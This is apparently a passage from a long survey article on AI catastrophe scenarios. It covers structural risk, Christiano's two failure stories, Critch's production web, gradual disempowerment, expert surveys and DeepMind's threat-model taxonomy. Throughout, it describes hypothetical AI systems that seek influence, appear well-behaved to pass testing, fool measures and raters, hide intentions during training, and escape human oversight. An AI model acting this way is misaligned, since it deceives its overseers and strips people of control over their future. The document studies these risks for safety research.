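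In the reverse case, a hypothetical world has one government and one AI system that advises it. Officials follow the advice because it is usually right, and they stop training people who could check it. After some decades nobody can govern without the AI, even though no rival pressured the government to rely on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a more realistic version, in which a country automates its armed forces through small, sensible decisions until removing the AI would leave it defenseless. Only one country has to become dependent for this to happen, although fear of other countries drives it.

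Chin combines the two notions by listing "multi-agent" among the defining features of gradual loss of control, which excludes the single adviser. The distinction matters for prevention because slower launch procedures would help against a flash war, and keeping human experts in practice would help against the single adviser, but neither would do much about companies that automate because their competitors do.

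### Structure beside accident and misuse

In 2019, discussions of AI risk commonly used two categories. *Misuse* means people using AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt politics. *Accident* means a system causing harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one person who could have acted differently. They added a *structural perspective*, which asks how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

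Their test is to imagine changing one agent's behavior. If the risk would stay about the same, its cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

One historical example is the railway system of 1914. Timetables interlocked so tightly that European governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive powers into a world war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly affect nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden submarines and missiles easy to track, even a purely defensive state would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war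 might not involve any AI system.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

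The test gives no clear answer here. If one engineer had refused to switch off the brake, a colleague under the same pressure might well have done it. But the chief executive could perhaps have removed much of that pressure alone. Whether the crash counts as structural therefore depends on which agent one imagines acting differently. This does little harm as long as structure is a perspective that complements accident and misuse, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented it. It becomes a problem when a framework makes "structural" a separate category alongside them.

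*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) accordingly treats structural risk as overlapping with accident and misuse, but also as including some risks that are neither. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah instead used blame to distinguish accidents from structural risks. He wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. By that standard the Uber crash is an accident, because one can blame the company.

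### Christiano's two stories

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a way of looking at risk but did not describe a route to the end of humanity. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two such routes in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong, and described what he expected to happen if researchers failed to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

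The first story, "you get what you measure", contrasts two tasks. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly measure success. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than crime, and easier to raise a person's wealth on paper than their control over resources. Machine learning makes people much better at tasks where success can be measured quickly.

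In the scenario Christiano calls going out "with a whimper", people give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit or a public sense of security. For a while they notice when a stand-in fails and correct it. As the world grows more complicated, the corrections become too hard for human reasoning, so people automate them too, again with measurable targets. Police systems keep complaints low by hiding failures and intimidating citizens, and advisers convince investors that their money has done good when it hasn't. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. States that slow down fall behind.

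In the second story, training searches through huge numbers of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake and score well because good performance helps them gain it. Testing for systems that *seem* well behaved makes matters worse if it mostly rewards skill at seeming so. Influence-seeking systems are useful and harmless while society could still recover from their failure. Once it no longer could, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off a cascade in which many automated systems stop cooperating at once. Christiano calls this going out "with a bang", but adds that it could also happen quietly, when generals give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

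Both stories involve many AI systems and a slow build-up, but only the first ends slowly, so "gradual" can describe how a danger grows, how it ends, or both. A slow route can also be violent. One commenter on Christiano's post complained that a journalist had read the first story as one where humans become irrelevant but do not go extinct. The commenter argued that if armies consist of robots by then, whatever controls the robots can also take the world by force.

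Another commenter thought even two stories left out too much and listed five more scenarios, including AI propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane. Christiano replied that two of the five, one of them a hardware overhang, would make his own stories worse without changing their outline. He said the other three were separate problems, so only those three would add new routes to a disjunctive argument.

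### The production web

Critch's 2021 post gave the automated economy of ARCHES a detailed plot. In outline:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies turn it into "management assistant" software.
2. Managers let the software do nearly all their work. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others follow.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with one another and with robotic factories. Together they form a *production web* that needs nothing from companies outside it.
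4. The companies replace their workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. It is hard to bring a legal case against them, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
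7. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, gradually run out.

Critch then changes the details, but humanity dies out in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the strict ones relax theirs. In a fast version driven by automated trading organizations, self-multiplying factories appear early in the second year.

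He calls such a process a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP). It is robust because it continues when something disturbs one participant, and agent-agnostic because different participants can carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group keeps going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course because companies that automate grow at the expense of those that don't. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

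Critch thinks the same events can be described in two compatible ways, as many agents destroying humanity together or as competitive pressure destroying it. The first description suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats RAAPs as essentially the same idea as structural risk, but Critch adds an explanation of why a bad structure lasts.

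The variants differ only in who does what and when. Competition is strong in all of them, and the conclusion depends on it, so the process may be less robust than the variants make it look. One reader who greatly admired the post noted that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against automation. If either effect is strong, the pressure in step 2 weakens and the remaining steps may not follow.

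### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligence. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, society breaks down, whereas Critch's web kills people by working too well. Smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

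She illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices have become entry points for criminals. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments cannot coordinate because citizens no longer know whom to believe. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

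None of these harms is existential by itself, and most had been discussed in a separate literature on AI ethics. Yampolskiy treats unemployment as a mild danger in its own right. In Kasirzadeh's account, it matters to human survival because it makes other shocks harder to absorb. The five harms are therefore contributing causes of one route rather than five new routes in a disjunctive argument, and reducing any of them might make the collapse less likely.

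Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic showed that damage spreads quickly, but the world economy recovered, and the hypothesis requires a permanent collapse. She also addresses the objection that so many interacting causes make prediction impossible. She answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor critical thresholds, but admits that the monitoring systems still need significant development.

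Her division also links speed to the number of systems, since a decisive catastrophe comes from a single superintelligence and an accumulative one from many AI systems. The flash war fits neither description because it is abrupt but needs no superintelligence. The case of the single adviser in the table also fits neither, because it is slow but involves only one system.

### Gradual disempowerment

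A slow route could also end without collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence while everything keeps running. Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, is one of its six authors. The paper focuses on large societal systems, especially the economy, culture and the state, and calls such a system *aligned* to the extent that it gives people what they want.

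According to Kulveit and colleagues, two things keep these systems aligned. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI would weaken both by offering a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.

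Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the United States' gross domestic product, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labor for over a century. People can buy what they want largely because they are paid to work. If AI does the work, by default workers lose that income and markets produce less of what people want. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages first rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers in such an economy would have little reason to worry until late in the process.

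Culture has always depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Once AI systems also create, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human communities to sustain it. A small early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and social media posts about it entered the training data of later models, some of which can now easily imitate it.

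Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats too many people risks a revolt. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would need its people much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. But it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf states. Saudi citizens are fairly well off by world standards but have little say in how their country is run. The order of events also seems to matter, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has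 remained one.

Saudi Arabia is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. This could end in extinction, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because Kulveit and colleagues, like Bostrom, count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

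Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy system may not correct a failing one, because influence between systems can work in either direction. A state can regulate a market, but companies that profit from automation can also lobby the state and advertise to the public. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

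Much of the argument depends on whether disempowerment would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that limited human influence at one time does not establish permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain influence. They add that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment at all. A critical commenter on the LessWrong page for *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that humanity as a whole would lose power and found it more plausible that a few people would gain too much, but agreed that some present safeguards would be hard to restore once lost.

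### Would loyal AI systems prevent this?

The most common objection to all these stories is that they stop being existential once each AI system serves its own user. A company's AI would work for shareholders who need oxygen, so it would try as hard to protect the air supply as to build the next factory, and it would warn them years before oxygen ran low. Christiano and other critics raised this objection to the production web, and the story's wording gives them some support. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

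The critics also doubt that competition puts human values at much of a disadvantage. Suppose ruthless companies reinvest 99 percent of their income, others reinvest 95 percent and spend the rest on people, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. By the time the ruthless companies have grown 10,000-fold, the others have grown 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900-fold. The others have lost roughly 30 percent of their relative size but are far from extinct.

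Critch replied that human control slows growth much more than human consumption does. He described a board of directors that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to keep it on course. Competitors abolish such meetings and move faster. The board then tells its own system to stop checking in, and the system obeys. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but a board that did so alone would fall behind. By the same arithmetic, if supervision halves a company's growth rate, the company grows 100-fold while its rivals grow 10,000-fold, and it ends up at 1 percent of their size.

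Christiano called it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" means. If it means following instructions, competition can produce a bad result even from aligned systems, because the instructions themselves result from competition. If it means serving people's deeper interests, the systems in Critch's story are not aligned. The practical disagreement is over whether a researcher does more good by making alignment cheaper or by helping companies and states reach agreements.

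Loyal systems might also help with the agreements by warning governments that everyone is heading for disaster, and a few large states control enough of the world economy to impose a slowdown. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful. They write that each system can follow its instructions while civilization as a whole drifts away from human interests, and that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their positions to those who don't.

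The objection is stronger against some endings than others. Governments have very strong reasons to keep the oxygen supply from running out, and loyal advisers would make the danger hard to miss. A slow loss of influence is harder to notice, and some people and institutions gain from it. Loyal AI therefore makes Critch's ending much less likely but does less to prevent relative disempowerment.

A related argument relies on ownership. In a 2025 interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to them and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea. But ownership protects people only while states enforce it, and people who own nothing to begin with would need redistribution.

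### Criticism and models from 2025 and 2026

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* judges the scenario about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned system might carry out their wishes better than they could. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control over the things people care about without controlling AI systems, much as a patient can decide whether to have an operation without controlling the surgeon's hands. The comparison holds only while people can refuse, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that ability.

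*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, develops a similar doubt into a sociological critique in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, in societies that slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumor that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, and fear of losing one's place to AI could likewise lead to mass movements, bans or violence before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a *social singularity*.

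The criticism is fair to both scenarios as plots, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss opposition and give reasons it might fail, including police AI that can predict and shut down unrest. Those reasons apply to a late stage, when the state already has such tools. Jedlička argues that the conflict may come earlier, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. That possibility makes a smooth decline less likely, but a violent struggle over AI could also be a catastrophe.

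*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that present institutions serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. It argues that if they have overestimated how well institutions serve people, the rest of their argument needs to be re-examined, including any policy that relies on such feedback. Kulveit and colleagues do say that the match between institutions and human preferences is incomplete, but they don't measure it.

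Two other papers try to say where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on elections and trust, which researchers still debate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at work and suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. If such teams outperform people working alone but produce results that reflect human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from those values while humans are still doing part of it.

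Loss of skill could also make people dependent on AI, even without competition between companies. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human ability as weakening when people delegate tasks and recovering with practice. It cites endoscopists whose detection rate for adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, fell by 21 percent when they lost AI assistance after twelve weeks of using it. In the model, human ability stays stable until AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85 on the model's scale, and then collapses. Recovery is so slow that the dependence is practically irreversible. In the model, occasional AI failures help because they force people to practice, and requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability.

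These figures depend on the model's equations, and nobody has observed such a threshold in a whole society. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that a gradual cause must have a gradual effect. If it is roughly right, a society could lose very little ability for years and then lose most of it quickly, so a good record would be poor evidence that its dependence on AI was safe.

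## The 2021 survey of which scenarios researchers found likely

By 2020 researchers had proposed many routes to AI catastrophe, but there was little evidence about which ones specialists found likely. To find out, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance that August. They invited 135 people from organizations such as CHAI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), they explained that critics had attacked the original scenarios and that most of the alternatives existed only as blog posts.

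The survey asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate how likely each of five scenarios, or an "other" option, was to have been the cause. Two of the five scenarios were Christiano's stories. Because the question is conditional, someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance can give the same answers as someone who thinks it has a 90 percent chance.

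| Scenario | The survey's description, condensed |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with goals "hostile to humanity" quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value |
| Christiano's second story | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or "permanently lose all influence over the future" |
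| Christiano's first story | AIs pursue "easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about", and humans permanently lose some influence. Cases that fit either scenario above don't count |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe through "the deliberate actions of humans". Without those developments it would not have happened |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI. Cases that fit the war scenario don't count |

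### What the researchers answered

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were similar, all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. (Medians don't have to add up to 100 percent.) The means were 15 to 18 percent for the five and 25 percent for "other". The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI systems take control. Most discussion in the field had been about such scenarios.

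Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which drew on the unpublished full paper, reported that the median respondent put the overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10 percent, with individual answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 percent. Multiplying the medians gives each named scenario a probability of roughly 1 percent, though medians don't combine exactly.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. They may have found the scenario less plausible over time, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett point out that they may instead have come to think other scenarios more likely to happen first. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the survey asked how likely each scenario was given that a catastrophe occurred. Suppose a researcher once gave a lone superintelligence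 a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and everything else together a 1 percent chance. The researcher's answer would have been 80 percent. After reading about wars and slow losses of control, the researcher raises "everything else" to 6 percent. The answer falls to 40 percent, although the researcher's estimate for a lone superintelligence has not changed and their estimate of the total risk has doubled.

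### How much they disagreed

The medians were similar, but individual answers varied widely. Every scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. For "Superintelligence", the lowest quarter of answers were 5 percent or less and the highest quarter were 20 percent or more.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett measured the spread by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the answers and their mean. It was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For comparison, they imagined six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The mean for every option would then be 100/6, or about 16.7 percent. One sixth of the respondents would be 83.3 points away from it and the other five sixths 16.7 points away, so the deviation would be

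(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points

The spread would be zero if everyone gave the same answers. The observed spread is between a third and two thirds of what complete polarization would produce.

Some of that spread may be guesswork. Respondents rated their confidence from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the kind of certainty one has about the odds of a fair die, and the median was 2. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found only weak correlations between favoring one scenario and favoring another, so the answers didn't form obvious camps. They noted that the correlations could have been stronger if they hadn't told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

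According to Astral Codex Ten, people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about failing to solve hard technical problems. The difference was roughly 10 percent versus 15 percent. This may be because each group understands the dangers nearest to its work, or because people choose their work based on the dangers they already fear, but the survey results don't show which.

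### Weaknesses of the design

The survey's scenarios overlap, although their descriptions rule out some double counting. In Christiano's second story, a war can set off the final collapse, so a war fought with AI weapons could belong there or under "war". Critch's flash war starts with a malfunction rather than a deliberate human act, so it doesn't fit the survey's war scenario, and respondents would have had to put it under "other". Clarke and his colleagues had noticed the overlap while testing the questions. One tester wanted the scenarios to be mutually exclusive, and after they made that change, the next tester wanted it undone.

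Overlap matters most when someone uses the figures to set priorities. One reader matched each scenario to a research field and calculated that cooperation research was half as important as research on the hardest alignment problems. The survey team replied that fields and scenarios don't match one to one. For example, some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

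The survey also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that people could have prevented by building a well-aligned AI. The survey team had meant to include such cases but agreed that they should have told respondents so. Respondents may therefore have differed on whether to count catastrophes that resulted from too little AI.

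The survey sampled people who worked on AI risk, and 44 percent of those invited didn't reply. Asking how likely each scenario is if a catastrophe happens reduces the resulting bias, because respondents' views on the overall chance of catastrophe don't matter. But it can't remove the influence of the arguments that drew them into the field. Almost all the scenarios except "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and many had received little scrutiny.

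The share that respondents assigned to "other" is the result most relevant to the older lists, because it indicates how much they thought the named scenarios left out. At 20 percent, it was larger than the share of any named scenario. Most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up. Some were variations on the three takeover scenarios, though, so part of the 20 percent reflects narrow descriptions of those scenarios rather than missing routes.

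### Sorting the takeover scenarios

Later in 2021, Clarke and a co-author compared seven published AI takeover scenarios to explain how they differ. They defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition excludes war and misuse. For each scenario, they looked at whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of misalignment is involved.

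The third feature concerns outer and inner misalignment. Developers train an AI system by rewarding behavior that scores well on some measure. In *outer misalignment*, the system pursues that measure, but the measure is wrong. In *inner misalignment*, the system learns a different goal from the one the measure describes, perhaps because gaining influence happened to be useful during training.

| Scenario | Growth of capabilities | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
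|---|---|---|---|
| A lone superintelligence | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Critch's "flash economy", in which several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide up the Earth | Sudden | Several | Outer |
| Christiano's first story | Incremental | Many | Outer |
| A later Christiano story, in which AIs make the world look good to people and end up controlling what people see | Incremental | Many | Outer |
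| Critch's production web | Incremental | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's second story | Incremental | Many | Inner |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's story, in which one of many AIs in the economy buys more computing power and outgrows the rest | Incremental | One | Outer or inner |

Three of the scenarios have identical entries, and Clarke and his co-author distinguished them by how badly the training measure misses what people want. They compared the measure to a window through which a system sees the world. People pass the point of no return sooner when the window is narrower. In Christiano's first story the window is wide, with many kinds of human feedback and statistics, so it would be hard for a system to harm people without the harm showing. They guessed that the AIs might leave some people alive, though powerless, about half the time. In the later Christiano story the window is narrower and easier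 to fool. In the production web, the measure covers little besides output, so nothing in the systems' goals restrains them from using up the drinking water.

This ordering is helpful, but it lists the production web under outer misalignment. That matches Christiano's view that the story is ordinary misalignment, which Critch disputes. If Critch is right, the web is only partly a takeover scenario, and making AIs obedient wouldn't prevent it.

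The table's first feature describes only how AI abilities grow, so Christiano's second story counts as incremental even though it ends suddenly. Clarke and his co-author estimated that their scenarios and the variations on them covered between 50 and 75 percent of the probability that survey respondents had assigned, probably closer to 50.

### Later surveys about routes

Few later surveys have repeated the question. In 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* counted only two surveys of safety and governance experts on the risks of advanced AI, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, still found a lack of data on which scenarios experts consider plausible. Field's own survey of 111 AI experts partly explains this lack. The experts tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools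 without goals of their own, a belief that gives them little reason to compare one misaligned takeover with another.

The later survey with the most similar respondents dates from February 2026, when the organizers of a summit on existential security questioned the leaders and researchers attending. Of the 59 who agreed to publication, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The group leaned very slightly toward fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents were judging where extra effort would help, so their answers may reflect how neglected they thought each risk was as much as how likely they thought it was.

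*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey of AI researchers in general, asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The answers don't show whether researchers rated a scenario highly because it seemed likely or because it seemed disastrous.

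In the same survey, one group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another group estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and the median answer was 10 percent. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Mentioning a specific route may have made the outcome easier to imagine. If so, adding up separate estimates for a long list of routes would exaggerate the total.

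Two panels from 2025 and 2026 came closer to asking which scenarios are likely, but they used a lower threshold for harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. The likely causes of the larger event may not be the ones people named for the smaller one, and neither measure would count a loss of human control without bloodshed.

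Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks, each person judging only the areas they knew. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies continued as usual. Dangerous AI capabilities came first at 21.5 percent, weapons and cyberattacks were at 21, and misalignment was at about 17. The experts' top three concerns varied widely, and no risk appeared on more than 27 percent of their lists.

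The survey's definition of "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths but also a loss of $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause, so the figures are weak evidence about the chance of extinction. The 24 risks also overlap. The list includes both competition between developers and the weapons it might hasten, and Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks given at least a 10 percent chance were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. If they all described the same event, it would be about 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

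## Sorting by technical cause: DeepMind's 2022 review of threat models

Clarke and his co-author had compared takeover scenarios by several features, including the kind of misalignment. A year later, members of the safety team at the AI company DeepMind made the technical cause one of their two main categories. They published two posts on November 1, 2022. *Clarifying AI X-risk* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk) sets out the categories and the team's own view, and *Threat Model Literature Review* assesses each of ten scenarios. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, credits both posts to the same eight people: Zac Kenton, Rohin Shah, David Lindner, Vikrant Varma, Mary Phuong, Ramana Kumar, Elliot Catt and Victoria Krakovna (whose forum name is Vika).

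The DeepMind team wanted to choose better research projects, and they judged each scenario by how much it helped with that. Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide a threat model into a *development model* of how people build the AI and a *risk model* of how it then causes catastrophe. Without the development model, researchers know what could go wrong but not which training method to work on.

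### Two technical causes

Machine learning researchers commonly distinguish failures on a system's training data from failures on unfamiliar input. The DeepMind team based its two causes on that distinction.

*Specification gaming* requires bad feedback on the actual training data. The team calls feedback good if it rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. *Goal misgeneralization* happens on unfamiliar input, when a system's abilities carry over but its goal does not. The system still competently pursues a goal, but not the one its designers intended, so a system that breaks down doesn't count.

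Suppose a company's purchasing system buys stolen goods because they are cheap. If the people who rated its work in training gave high marks for low prices without asking where the goods came from, the cause is specification gaming. If no stolen goods came up in training, the ratings may all have been correct, but the system may still have learned to buy whatever is cheapest, which is goal misgeneralization. If the system orders at random when given an unfamiliar catalog, the failure is neither of these.

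The test for feedback depends only on the AI's outputs, not on the reasons behind them. An AI that behaves perfectly in training to hide its intentions has therefore received good feedback, and if it later turns on its makers, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

The definition also counts a failure as specification gaming if even one of a huge number of ratings was bad, whether or not that rating made a difference. The team calls this the main drawback of its definition. Any large set of human ratings contains mistakes, so nearly every real failure would involve some specification gaming under a strict reading. In practice, the reviewers classified each scenario by the cause its author emphasized.

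A commenter went further and argued that nobody could provide good feedback in this sense, because raters see only part of the world and a capable system could fake what they see. Someone replied in the thread that this standard was too demanding, and that a better aim is feedback that takes account of everything the AI knows.

Some scenarios involve both causes, so the team added a column for them. The columns still don't cover every scenario. Yampolskiy's cosmic ray, for example, reverses a system's goal even though the training feedback was fine and the input may be ordinary, so neither cause applies.

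### Two paths to catastrophe

The grid's two rows show how the failure becomes a catastrophe. In *misaligned power-seeking*, problems with an AI system's goals lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend, since more power gives it more options for achieving those goals. In *interaction of multiple systems*, the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop or replace.

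The team expected many AI systems in every realistic scenario, so the number of systems doesn't determine a scenario's row. Christiano's second story, in which many influence-seeking AIs eventually stop cooperating, therefore falls under power-seeking.

| | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned power-seeking** | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith; Christiano's second story; Cotra; Ngo; Shah | Soares; Hubinger |
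| **Interaction of multiple systems** | Critch's production web; Christiano's first story | ? | ? |

Eight of the ten scenarios involve power-seeking, and it could easily have been nine. Christiano's original wording left open whether the AIs in his first story seek power, and his later comments suggested that he imagined they did. The reviewers analyzed the version without power-seeking because it differs most from the other scenarios and because many readers understand the story that way. If they had followed Christiano's comments, Critch's production web would have been the only scenario in the bottom row.

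The question marks stand for combinations that the reviewers had not found in the literature and invited others to fill in. In one possible example, the systems running electricity, freight and food orders learn, over years of normal operation, to keep one another's orders flowing. Their feedback is good, because during those years this also keeps people fed. Then comes a drought unlike anything in training, and keeping the orders flowing no longer keeps people fed. The systems, none of which seeks power, go on competently filling one another's orders while the shops are empty, and no city can switch them off because nothing else can make the deliveries.

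The bottom row may need more columns as well. The team wrote that it hadn't analyzed scenarios with multiple systems much and that these could have other technical causes. Critch's flash war, for instance, begins with an ordinary malfunction.

### The models that run through power-seeking

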